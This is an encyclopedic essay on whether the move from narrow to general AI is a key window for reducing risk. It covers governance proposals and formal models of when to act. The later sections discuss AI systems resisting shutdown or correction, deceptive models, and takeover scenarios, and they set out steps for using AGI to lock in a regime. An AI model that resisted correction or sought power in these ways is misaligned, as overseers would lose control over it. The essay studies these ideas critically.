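# The transition from narrow to general AI as a window for reducing risk

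## The argument and where it comes from

The first successful artificial intelligence (AI) programs each did one thing well, and companies are now building systems that do many things. Some researchers and policy advisers think this transition from narrow to general AI is the best time, and perhaps the last, to reduce the risk from the much more capable AI that may follow.

The argument depends on a distinction between kinds of AI. Narrow AI handles one task or a few. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat world champions at the board game Go but could do nothing else. General-purpose AI handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. An early example was DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The large language models behind ChatGPT are a more familiar example. Artificial general intelligence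 (AGI) would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Jerome Glenn's *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* gives the example of a system that takes an objective, searches data sources, telephones people and rewrites its own code to gain whatever ability it lacks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in practically every field. Nobody has built one, but Glenn describes a hypothetical system that is probably more intelligent than all of humanity combined and acts on goals it has set for itself.

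The borders between these kinds of AI are vague, and Glenn has moved them. In early 2023 he put ChatGPT in a grey area between narrow and general AI. By 2025 he was counting AI that answers questions and writes software as narrow, and he put AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, in the grey area. People also disagree about whether the best current models are already AGI.

### Glenn's version

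The most explicit statement of the argument comes from Glenn, a futurist who runs the Millennium Project, a Washington think tank with more than seventy local groups around the world. He starts from superintelligence and works backwards. In his February 2023 paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, he distinguishes AGI, whose goals are set by people, from superintelligence, which sets its own goals without human awareness or understanding. He expects superintelligence to grow out of AGI, though he concedes in a note that it might arise separately.

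Regulators have no means of controlling a system that picks its own goals, but an AGI still has developers, sellers and users, whom a government can license, inspect and stop. Glenn therefore concludes that governing the "initial conditions" of AGI, meaning the properties and safeguards it has from the outset, seems to be the only way to influence how a superintelligence will treat people. In 2025 he again argued that people may be unable to control directly how superintelligence emerges and acts, but that they can write national and international rules for how AGI is created, licensed, used and governed. He added that how well they manage the transition to AGI will probably shape the transition to superintelligence.

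Glenn's draft list of such conditions has eighteen entries. According to the list, an AGI should be open to continuous audit, with an automatic off-switch that trips when the audit finds a failure and that the AGI cannot disable. It should copy itself only under human supervision and keep a log of changes to its neural network, like an aircraft's flight recorder. An engineer could at least try to build these features. Another entry is more a statement of the whole problem than a condition, because it requires an explanation of how an AGI could be more intelligent than people without having more power than they do.

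Glenn also says the body enforcing the list must meet three requirements. It must keep up with changes in AGI or even anticipate them. It must have authority everywhere, because an AGI built outside the rules could still become destructive. And it must exist before AGI does, because otherwise AGI will develop faster than regulators can follow. He writes that each requirement looks unfeasible and the three together look impossible, but that people once thought the same about sailing around the world and landing on the moon.

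It is less clear how much the first transition decides, and Glenn's wording varies. The 2023 paper opens with the claim that AGI's initial conditions will determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity. A few pages later, Glenn writes that they "determine or at least influence" it, and by 2025 he writes that managing the first transition well is "likely" to shape the second. He also allows that superintelligence might follow AGI almost at once, after years, or never. That range is wide for an argument about timing, because a great deal could still happen after AGI arrives if the gap lasts many years.

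Glenn explains the idea to general audiences by comparing AI development to raising a child. Narrow AI is like a young child, whose parents decide what it wears, what it eats and when it sleeps. AGI is like a teenager, whose parents keep some control but no longer decide those things. Superintelligence is like an adult, whose parents have no control. Glenn argues that people who want to shape superintelligence have to concentrate on the transition from narrow AI to AGI, just as parents who want to raise a good adult have to concentrate on the transition from childhood to adolescence.

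The comparison is easy to grasp, but it makes people somewhat more confident about AI than the evidence justifies. Parents know roughly when adolescence comes and what usually follows because billions of people have been through it, but nobody has raised a superintelligence. The comparison also fits badly with the demand that the rules exist before AGI does. If AGI is the teenager, people still have some control after it arrives and can influence the outcome until it reaches adulthood.

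### How the argument developed

A related argument dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could prevent people from correcting it, so they must solve the problem of control beforehand. Good and Bostrom both placed the critical moment at the arrival of a machine that surpasses people, while Glenn places it one stage earlier.

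Glenn put the case to governments on 11 October 2021, at an online meeting of the foresight community of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. According to The Millennium Project (2021), about 200 people attended, mostly government foresight staff. In the slides, *Global Governance of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence (ANI)* (2021), he warned that if people did not get AGI's initial conditions right, superintelligence could quickly evolve beyond their understanding. He called the governance of the transition "a key test of our age" and wanted work on international rules to begin, because he expected them to take at least ten years and some experts thought AGI was possible within that time.

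According to The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023), the European Commission then commissioned the February 2023 paper to help plan its research programme for 2025 to 2027. Some of that paper now seems unhurried. Glenn wrote in it that AGI would probably take ten more years, which left time to draw up the list of conditions and revisit it often.

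Later in 2023 the Millennium Project published *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, which collects the views of 55 experts and prominent figures on 22 questions about AGI. They came from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Russia, and included Sam Altman of OpenAI, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The team interviewed only some of the 55, although people often describe the study as a set of interviews. Others sent written answers, and the team took the remaining views from online statements, including Altman's, which came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog.

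The questions also did not test Glenn's thesis. The third asked which initial conditions, rules and guardrails would keep a superintelligence against humanity's interest from emerging later, which assumes that early conditions can have this effect. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, funded the work, and two of the 55, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, belong to that institute. The answers still have some value, but for these reasons they cannot show what share of the field agrees with Glenn.

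Several answers concern timing. Tegmark argued that by the time the public sees AI far smarter than people, it will be too late to act, much as it was for the Neanderthals once *Homo sapiens* had surpassed them. Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute observed that regulation has usually followed a disaster, but that this may not work with AGI, which may be in control by then. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warned that developers may be unable to fix unintended consequences afterwards.

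Others saw the transition differently. Altman wanted to avoid a situation in which people get only one chance to get it right. He favored releasing weaker systems first and learning from each, so that the transition would be gradual and allow many small corrections. Lambert Hogenhout, a data chief at the UN Secretariat, doubted that AGI would arrive at any one moment. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram said that initial conditions are not enough to predict with certainty what a model will do, which is a problem for a plan that relies on them.

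Someone can believe that the early period matters without accepting Glenn's remedy. Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI company SingularityNET, thinks much like Glenn about upbringing. In his view, AIs that spend their early years killing, spying and cheating people in financial markets might grow up nasty, while AIs that teach children and help with medical care might grow up kind. But unlike Glenn, he expects a better result if governments mostly keep out of AI development.

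The argument reached the United Nations by way of the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents that dates from 1992. At its 2024 meeting in Seoul the Council called for a panel of experts on AGI, and Glenn became its chair. The other eight members, who sat in their personal capacities, were:

- Renan Araujo (Brazil), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy
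- Yoshua Bengio (Canada), of the Université de Montréal
- Joon Ho Kwak (South Korea), technical adviser to the Korean AI safety institute
- Lan Xue (China), chair of the national expert committee on AI governance
- Stuart Russell (United Kingdom and United States), of the University of California, Berkeley
- Jaan Tallinn (Estonia), a founder of Skype and investor in AI safety
- Mariana Todorova (Bulgaria), her country's representative in a UNESCO group on AI ethics
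- José Jaime Villalobos (Costa Rica), of the Future of Life Institute

The panel met online from January 2025, took a first version to the Council's meeting in Bratislava in April, and released its report on 28 May. Every member believed that AGI could well arrive within the decade. They wrote that once it does, its impact may be irreversible and people may be unable to restore reliable oversight. The futurist David Wood reprints the passage in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025). The panel also recommended new UN institutions.

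The panel included Bengio, Russell and Lan Xue, which gave the argument more standing than a think tank could. But it did not start out neutral on urgency, because the Council's terms of reference instructed members to stress the urgency of dealing with AGI as soon as possible. Those terms are annexed to UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the Dutch edition of the report. The panel also left out a step that is central to Glenn's own version of the argument, in which AGI is a worry chiefly because of what it will turn into. The panel treated AGI itself as something people might lose control of, and on that view there is less time to act.

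Glenn's book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, also appeared in 2025. He writes in The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the book summarises the 55 experts' views, adds a wider panel's assessment of possible regulations, and includes the AI model Claude's answers to the 22 questions for comparison.

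His starting point has shifted. In *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (January 2026), Glenn wrote of managing the transition to AGI from "today's frontier AIs", although the comparison with children still began with narrow AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (May 2026), a set of slides for the Council, he divided AGI into early, mid and later stages and noted that some people think the early stage has arrived. If they are right, the world has already missed his 2023 requirement that governance come before AGI. The threshold that matters would then be the start of the middle stage, when systems can rewrite their own code and improve themselves, which he thought possible in two to five years.

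### Four premises

Without the history and the imagery, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. The arrival of AGI largely settles what follows. If people could put a bad start right later on, the start would matter much less. Glenn's initial conditions and the panel's warning of irreversible effects both belong here.
2. People can recognise the transition while they are in it. A period that historians can identify only afterwards is no help to a government deciding what to do this year.
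3. Useful action is possible before the transition is complete. Somebody has to know enough about a system that does not yet exist to write an audit for it, or a law, and the audit or law has to work on the real thing.
4. The same action afterwards is too late, or much harder.

Glenn's argument depends on both the first claim, that AGI's arrival settles the future, and the last, that early action works better than late action. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because either could be true alone. If competition between states fixes how AGI turns out, whatever anyone does beforehand, then AGI's arrival settles the future, but early action is as useless as late action. If AGI settles very little, but companies and armies come to depend on it within a few years and resist any limit on its use, then rules are much easier to pass early, even though nothing irreversible has happened.

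The argument treats the transition from narrow to general AI as a window, meaning a period in which a given effort lowers risk more than the same effort would before or after it. For example, a builder can shape concrete while it is wet, but can do nothing with it before the mixer arrives and very little once it has set. In August 2023, the Millennium Project's press release *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* called the window for developing effective governance short.

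A deadline is a weaker idea than a window, because it marks the point after which effort fails without implying that any moment before then is better than another. An application counts the same whether it arrives a month early or an hour early. Much of Glenn's reasoning concerns a deadline. He argues that work should start now because rules take years to build and AGI may be only years away. That is a reason to begin early, but it would have been an equally good reason in 2001. To show that the transition is a window, he would also need to show that a year of work during it achieves more than a year of work did when AI could only play chess or read scans.

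A dangerous period is also different from one in which efforts to reduce risk achieve more. A ship is in most danger during a storm, but its crew can mend the hull more easily in harbour. Glenn and the panel point to companies racing one another and to AI models that already show deceptive behaviour. These are reasons to think the transition dangerous, but they do not show whether efforts to reduce risk would achieve more during it.

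## What makes one period better than another for reducing risk

Whether the transition is a window for reducing risk depends on whether a year of work achieves more then than at other times. The philosophers who have studied this question mostly considered existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Their answers vary with the kind of work, since the best decade for safety research may be a poor one for founding a movement.

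### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one reason to delay this work and four reasons to do it soon.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. It might then turn out that AI was not the largest risk, that another part of AI mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better route. In any of these cases, someone who started later would have wasted less effort.

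Course setting, or choosing the direction of later work, is more valuable when done early. For example, a movement that is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists gains more from finding this out in its second year than in its twentieth.

Self-improvement also favours early work. Ord uses the term for any lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree, better management or political influence. People usually study at the start of a career because they then have longer to use what they learned.

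Growth means using labour to produce more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruitment can increase labour faster than that until everyone who is easily persuaded has joined. Ord thought an hour of recruiting early on could well yield a hundred hours of work later, but he also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

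The last factor is serial depth. Some research has steps that must be done in order, however many people work on it, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure of this factor, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

Ord roughly estimated the size of these effects. Research on a specific risk in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. Based on these guesses, he advised building general resources first and doing the specialist work nearer the time. He allowed some early technical research, mainly because it would show whether a risk was credible, earn academic respect and give a young movement something concrete to support.

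That advice assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. The median among a group of leading researchers was 2050. Those dates were then 25 to 35 years away. By 2025, every member of Glenn's UN panel thought AGI could well arrive within the decade, and such a short wait changes each factor.

Growth loses the most value when time is short, because a movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times larger in 25 years but only two and a half times larger in five. Self-improvement also loses value, since a student who takes a three-year degree with five years left has only two years to use it. Course setting has less time to produce benefits too, but a change of direction that takes a month to work out can still be well worth the effort.

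Nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful, matters less because researchers can now experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Serial depth, the number of stages that must be done in sequence, strictly limits which programmes they can finish. If only five years remain, researchers can't complete a programme of ten one-year stages, and they have to start a programme of five immediately.

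This gives some support to the idea of a window, at least for technical research and detailed rules. The best time for that work is late enough for people to see what they are dealing with and early enough for them to finish. Glenn's argument from lead times supports only the second condition. But the same reasoning puts the best time for recruiting and training well before the transition, so no single period is best for every kind of work.

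### What makes a time influential

Growth also makes it awkward to compare periods. If savings compound, people in an earlier century can always do more good than people in a later one by investing and passing the money on. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, avoids this problem by leaving investment out. He defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. His 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* counts one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct work only, to a longtermist altruist living in the first than to one living in the second. A longtermist is someone especially concerned with how the far future goes.

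On this definition, influence depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have set the course of the human future but had no way of knowing it. That moment was pivotal but not influential, because nobody could have used it on purpose. The arrival of AGI could be pivotal in the same way. Even if Glenn is right that early conditions shape everything afterwards, a government might be unable to make much use of that fact because it cannot tell which conditions matter.

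If people will know more later, that is a reason to hold resources back. Suppose the right project is worth one unit of value, and you have a 60% chance of choosing it while a successor will have an 80% chance. MacAskill points out that you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to let the successor choose.

MacAskill doubted that the present is the most influential time, and gave two arguments. The first is that the starting probability is very low. If a trillion trillion people are still to live, the chance that a randomly placed person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten million, whereas a decent randomised trial multiplies them by about three. MacAskill thought the informal arguments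 about AI and other dangers fell far short of that strength.

His second argument extrapolates from history. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms, took slavery for granted and could have done almost nothing about asteroids. That person would have done better to pass resources on to us, and we may likewise do better to pass ours on to people who know more. Money invested at a 5% real return also grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries.

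*The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) criticises both arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in the definition. The argument from starting probabilities has a more practical weakness when applied to AI. A funder choosing between 2027 and 2040 does not need to know whether either year beats every other year in a billion-year future. MacAskill accepted that only the times to which people can actually pass resources matter for action, but replied that even over the next thousand years, the starting probability that today is the best moment is low. Over two or three decades, though, there are far fewer years to compare, so each has a much higher starting probability of being the best.

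The argument from history still applies over decades, because people keep learning. But it depends on someone at the later date being able to act on what they have learned. If AI takes control from people, or a small group uses AI to do so, there may be no one who can put the savings to good use. MacAskill has since told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had really changed his view of AI timelines and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. That does not affect his definition, but it makes a plan to save for two centuries much harder to defend.

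### Planning for an unknown date

Ord's advice works best if people know roughly when the danger will come, which they don't. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that this uncertainty is a reason to do more direct work early, aimed at the possibility that AI arrives soon.

Fewer people can prepare for AI that comes in five years than for AI that comes in fifty, because only those already at work can do so in time. If each extra year of work adds less than the one before, a year spent on the early scenario achieves more because fewer people will ever work on it. The early scenario can then deserve more effort than its probability alone would suggest.

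Cotton-Barratt turned this into a formula. He compared AI that arrives within twenty years of 2015 (S, for soon) with AI that arrives in the five decades after that (L, for later):

value of work on S ÷ value of work on L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, and n measures how relevant today's work will prove to be, which is the nearsightedness Ord describes. The last term, r, is the total work the problem will have received by the time someone needs the solution.

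The total is in the denominator because of an assumption about difficulty. Cotton-Barratt thinks that when nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of work or ten thousand, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra year is worth about a hundred times more at 10 researcher-years than at 1,000.

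He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to later arrival, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so by these figures work on early arrival was worth roughly three times as much as work on later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely.

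That calculation leaves out growth, so Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which today's work attracts more work in proportion. In this model, the value of work on a problem depends on how much work the problem has already received, not on the date. The median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

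The inputs were very shaky. Only five people estimated each quantity, except the probabilities, which had eight estimates. For the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives about 0.12 and combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt himself noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

His "soon" ended in 2035, and arrival by then no longer looks unlikely. If early and later arrival were equally likely and nothing else had changed, work that assumes early arrival would be more valuable under both models, by factors of 15 and 3. But much more safety work now assumes early arrival, which lowers the value of adding to it.

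Cotton-Barratt thought people might also neglect unlikely early scenarios because they dislike looking foolish. If someone rightly gives early arrival a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it, the effort will look foolish afterwards in 99 cases out of 100.

### Leverage and the value of what survives

Preventing a disaster is worth more if the future it saves is a good one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a January note by Mia Taylor and MacAskill for that research group, adds this to the comparison. Leverage here means the good that a unit of effort does if a given scenario comes about, leaving aside how likely the scenario is. The note defines it by two products:

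- For work against AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's wishes, leverage is the reduction in the chance of takeover multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens.
- For work on making that future better, leverage is the increase in its value multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

In the first case, for example, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth little if a dictator would run the world anyway.

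Forethought compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development. If that happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, in a world much like the present one, and progress afterwards is very fast. By 2035, governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, progress is probably slower, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and safety researchers have had two decades to learn and build resources.

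Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities to compare how good the future would be in each case. They assumed for each estimate that no AI takeover happens and that the earlier items on the list have gone well.

| Estimate | 2027: Taylor | 2027: MacAskill | 2035: Taylor | 2035: MacAskill | 2045: Taylor | 2045: MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80.1% | 80% | 86.5% | 75% | 80.1% |
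| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 98.5% | 96% | 97% | 95% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 16% | 65% | 19.5% | 55% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain well with others | 50% | 34.5% | 55% | 41.6% | 40% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future (1 = near the best possible) | 0.21 | 0.044 | 0.27 | 0.068 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The bottom row is the product of the four above it, although Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16. Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of how good the future will be after a 2027 arrival differ about fivefold, but only the ratios between dates matter here, and those are closer. The future after a 2035 arrival is 29% more valuable than after a 2027 arrival on Taylor's figures, and 54% more valuable on MacAskill's. The note rounds this to 30 to 50%.

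The main worry about 2027 is that very fast progress lets a company or government seize power. The main worry about 2045 is that authoritarian states, especially China, have more influence. Both put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about one half if China gains a decisive advantage, so a reader who disagrees about Chinese politics could rank the periods differently while agreeing about AI.

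Someone working against takeover should therefore plan for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists may well meet this condition, because they can start today, few others can, and a short scenario lacks people rather than money. Funders probably don't meet it. New organisations need staff and new staff need training, so nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A longer wait gives funders time to expand, and may also let them pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people still control. Forethought therefore advises funders to plan for something closer to 2035.

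The best period is different for work on the quality of the future, where Forethought tentatively favours scenarios around 2045. It expects the chance of avoiding takeover to rise with a longer wait, but cannot tell whether the future becomes easier or harder to improve.

For some projects, it is clear without any calculation when they would help most. A campaign to interest schoolchildren in AI safety does little to reduce risk in 2027. Supporting a candidate for a junior political office can help by 2035, once the candidate has reached a more senior one. A detailed plan that uses only existing safety techniques is most useful if AI comes soon.

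*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) proposes that people measure timelines by what they can still do to shape the outcome, rather than by what AI can do. It also argues that research aimed at late arrival is at a disadvantage, both because more people will have time to do it and because researchers have to guess at a situation that may look quite different from today's. A master's degree is a safer way to prepare for a long wait, because the graduate can apply it to whatever situation arises. Here tlevin, who mostly expects a shorter wait, is using Ord's argument for general resources.

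Taylor and MacAskill call their work a rough research note and acknowledge that its numbers are fragile. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the most valuable future in the short scenario. They care more about the method, which is to ask what a reduction in risk is worth as well as how large it is. They also compare different arrival dates, whereas Glenn's thesis compares work before AGI with work after it.

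### Waiting and launching

If people can influence when general AI arrives, as well as prepare for it, they have to weigh two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts, while transition risk is incurred once, during the change from one condition to another. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives asteroid strikes as an example of state risk and the launch of the first superintelligence as an example of transition risk. Delaying the launch gives researchers more time to make the superintelligence safe, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to the dangers that a safe one could remove.

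McAleese guessed that a launch in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so a delay would easily be worthwhile if they were the only other dangers. The choice is difficult only because of dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics.

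In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares deciding when to launch superintelligence to deciding when to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A better surgeon may be available next year, but the patient may not live that long. He attributes to Binder (2021) the rule that one should stop waiting and launch once the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly background hazard.

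Let h be the yearly chance that some other catastrophe ends everything, and let p be the chance that a launch today would go safely. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until launch multiplied by p. Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until launch at the rate h and raises p at the rate p′/p, where p′ is the yearly increase in p. Waiting therefore improves the chance of a good outcome as long as p′/p is larger than h.

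In an example with invented numbers, launch risk starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year, while the background hazard is 1% a year. At the start, p is 80% and rising by 2 percentage points a year. That is a proportional gain of 2.5% a year, which exceeds the background hazard, so waiting improves the overall chance of success. After about 8 years, launch risk has fallen to 9% and the proportional gain to 1%. Launching then gives the highest overall chance of success, 84%, compared with 80% for launching at once. Waiting 20 years would bring the chance back down to about 80%, because the accumulated risk of other catastrophes would offset the lower launch risk.

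If the background hazard is only 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 30 years and the chance of success is 96%. If it is 2.5% or more, the best wait is zero. Decision-makers who care mainly about themselves would base the wait on the hazard they face. A government that sees a 5% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would launch the AI immediately by this rule, even if the hazard to humanity as a whole were tiny.

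A high launch risk does not by itself justify a long wait. With a 1% hazard, if the 20% launch risk fell by only 4% of its current value each year, waiting would gain nothing. If it halved every eight months, a three-year wait would be enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his model, which counts the expected years of life of people now alive. In that model, very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch.

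In the same example, work done before the launch can raise the chance of success in two ways. If safety researchers double the rate at which launch risk falls, from a tenth of its current level each year to a fifth, the best wait drops to about 7 years and the chance of success rises from 84% to 89%. If other people instead halve the background hazard, by preventing wars or pandemics, the best wait grows to about 14 years and the chance of success also rises to 89%. The two results are exactly equal because the chance of success in this model depends only on the starting risk and the ratio of the two rates.

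All this assumes that somebody can choose the launch date, that a safe launch ends the danger, and that safety improves at a steady pace. The nearsightedness Ord describes is a reason to doubt the last assumption. An extra year may reduce the risk very little while researchers can only guess at a future system's design, but a great deal once they can test something close to it. This is partly why Bostrom would rather pause briefly after AGI exists than slow its development beforehand.

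## Does the arrival of general AI settle what follows?

Glenn's argument depends on the arrival of AGI settling much of what happens afterwards. An AI that people cannot correct could take control of the world. People or governments could use AGI to keep themselves in power, or their values in force, indefinitely. Or the developers of the first general systems could make design choices that all later systems inherit. Each of these results would last only if something more were true.

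### An AI that nobody can correct

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves. People have the one advantage of getting to build the stronger mind, but Bostrom expected them to have only one chance to use it. According to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the book, this is because a running AI will resist changes to its final goals. An interview in the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) reported that Bostrom still thought humankind had only one chance to get the transition right.

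*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the usual explanation of why an AI would resist being switched off to two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even if it didn't hate people, it would have a reason to stop them switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off.

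In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers have to develop safety methods on AIs too weak to overpower humanity, but that those methods then have to work on an AI strong enough to do so. If a method fails on a weak AI, the engineers can study the failure and try again, but nobody could try again after a failure on the strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't reach once it has left.

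Several things have to go wrong before an AI takes control in this way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a leading version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in four steps:

1. Developers will find it much harder to build aligned AI than to build misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy.
2. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
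3. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
4. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

A critic can reject any of these. The paper challenges the second by pointing out that even if nearly every intelligent agent values certain things, that does not mean a person would rob a bank tomorrow if they could get away with it. An agent can find an aim useful without pursuing it by every available means.

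*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similarly qualified argument about resistance to shutdown. An AI with a fixed objective that makes no allowance for shutdown may score better on that objective by staying on. A different objective, or different conditions of use, could favour cooperation. An AI that does resist may fail, depending on its abilities, the access people have given it and the safeguards they have in place. Anyone arguing that resistance would lead to existential harm also has to show that the damage would be large and permanent.

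It is hardest to show that the first AGI would settle the outcome permanently. Suppose a system matches people at most cognitive tasks but runs on its developer's servers and depends on human staff to keep the power on. If it resists correction, the developer has a serious problem but can probably still shut it down. To keep control permanently, an AI would have to defeat everyone who opposed it, including people with their own AIs. It would also have to run power stations and chip factories without human help and keep the same goals through every upgrade.

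The one-chance argument is about the first AI that can do all this, which need not be the first AGI. If the two arrive within months of each other, Glenn can treat AGI as the decisive event. If they arrive ten years apart, people have ten years to find and correct faults in general systems, as they already do with current models. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that those corrections are all practice on weaker systems, and that the last step is still untested. That is a fair reply, but it places the danger at the later threshold rather than at the arrival of AGI.

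### People who use AGI to stay in power

An AI that does exactly what its owners want could also settle the future. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes this as a dilemma. Fully aligned AGI pursues human goals, so it will work just as hard towards a bad outcome if the people directing it are thoughtless or malicious. If the AGI is powerful enough to dominate humanity, those people could use it to do so. Progress on alignment therefore lowers the risk of AI takeover but makes AGI a better tool for a would-be dictator.

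Rulers have always wanted to stay in power, and so far all of them have eventually lost it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could change this, because it would become technically feasible to build institutions that pursue the same values for at least millions of years. MacAskill restates and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), with the example of a dominant world power that wants to make its constitution permanent. It could do so in four steps:

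1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AGI the means to enforce it, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether its successors have drifted from their goals as they learned.

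MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

The same essay examines whether the things that brought down past regimes would still do so after AGI. Death removes even the most secure ruler, but if Stalin could have trained an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. New generations grow up with different values, but after AGI most new minds will probably be artificial, with preferences chosen by their makers. A dictator might then need no secret police, since the population would sincerely approve. Inventions have upset many old orders, but important inventions may run out. Foreign rivals would no longer matter if one power dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no power could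 conquer another.

MacAskill thinks settling other star systems might have that last effect, because whoever reached a system first could hold it indefinitely. Settlement might also come sooner than people expect, because sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to light speed would take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

These conditions are demanding, and most of them concern technology that would arrive after AGI. MacAskill answers that a regime doesn't need all of that technology at the start. A world government that was nearly sure of staying in power for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the following 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

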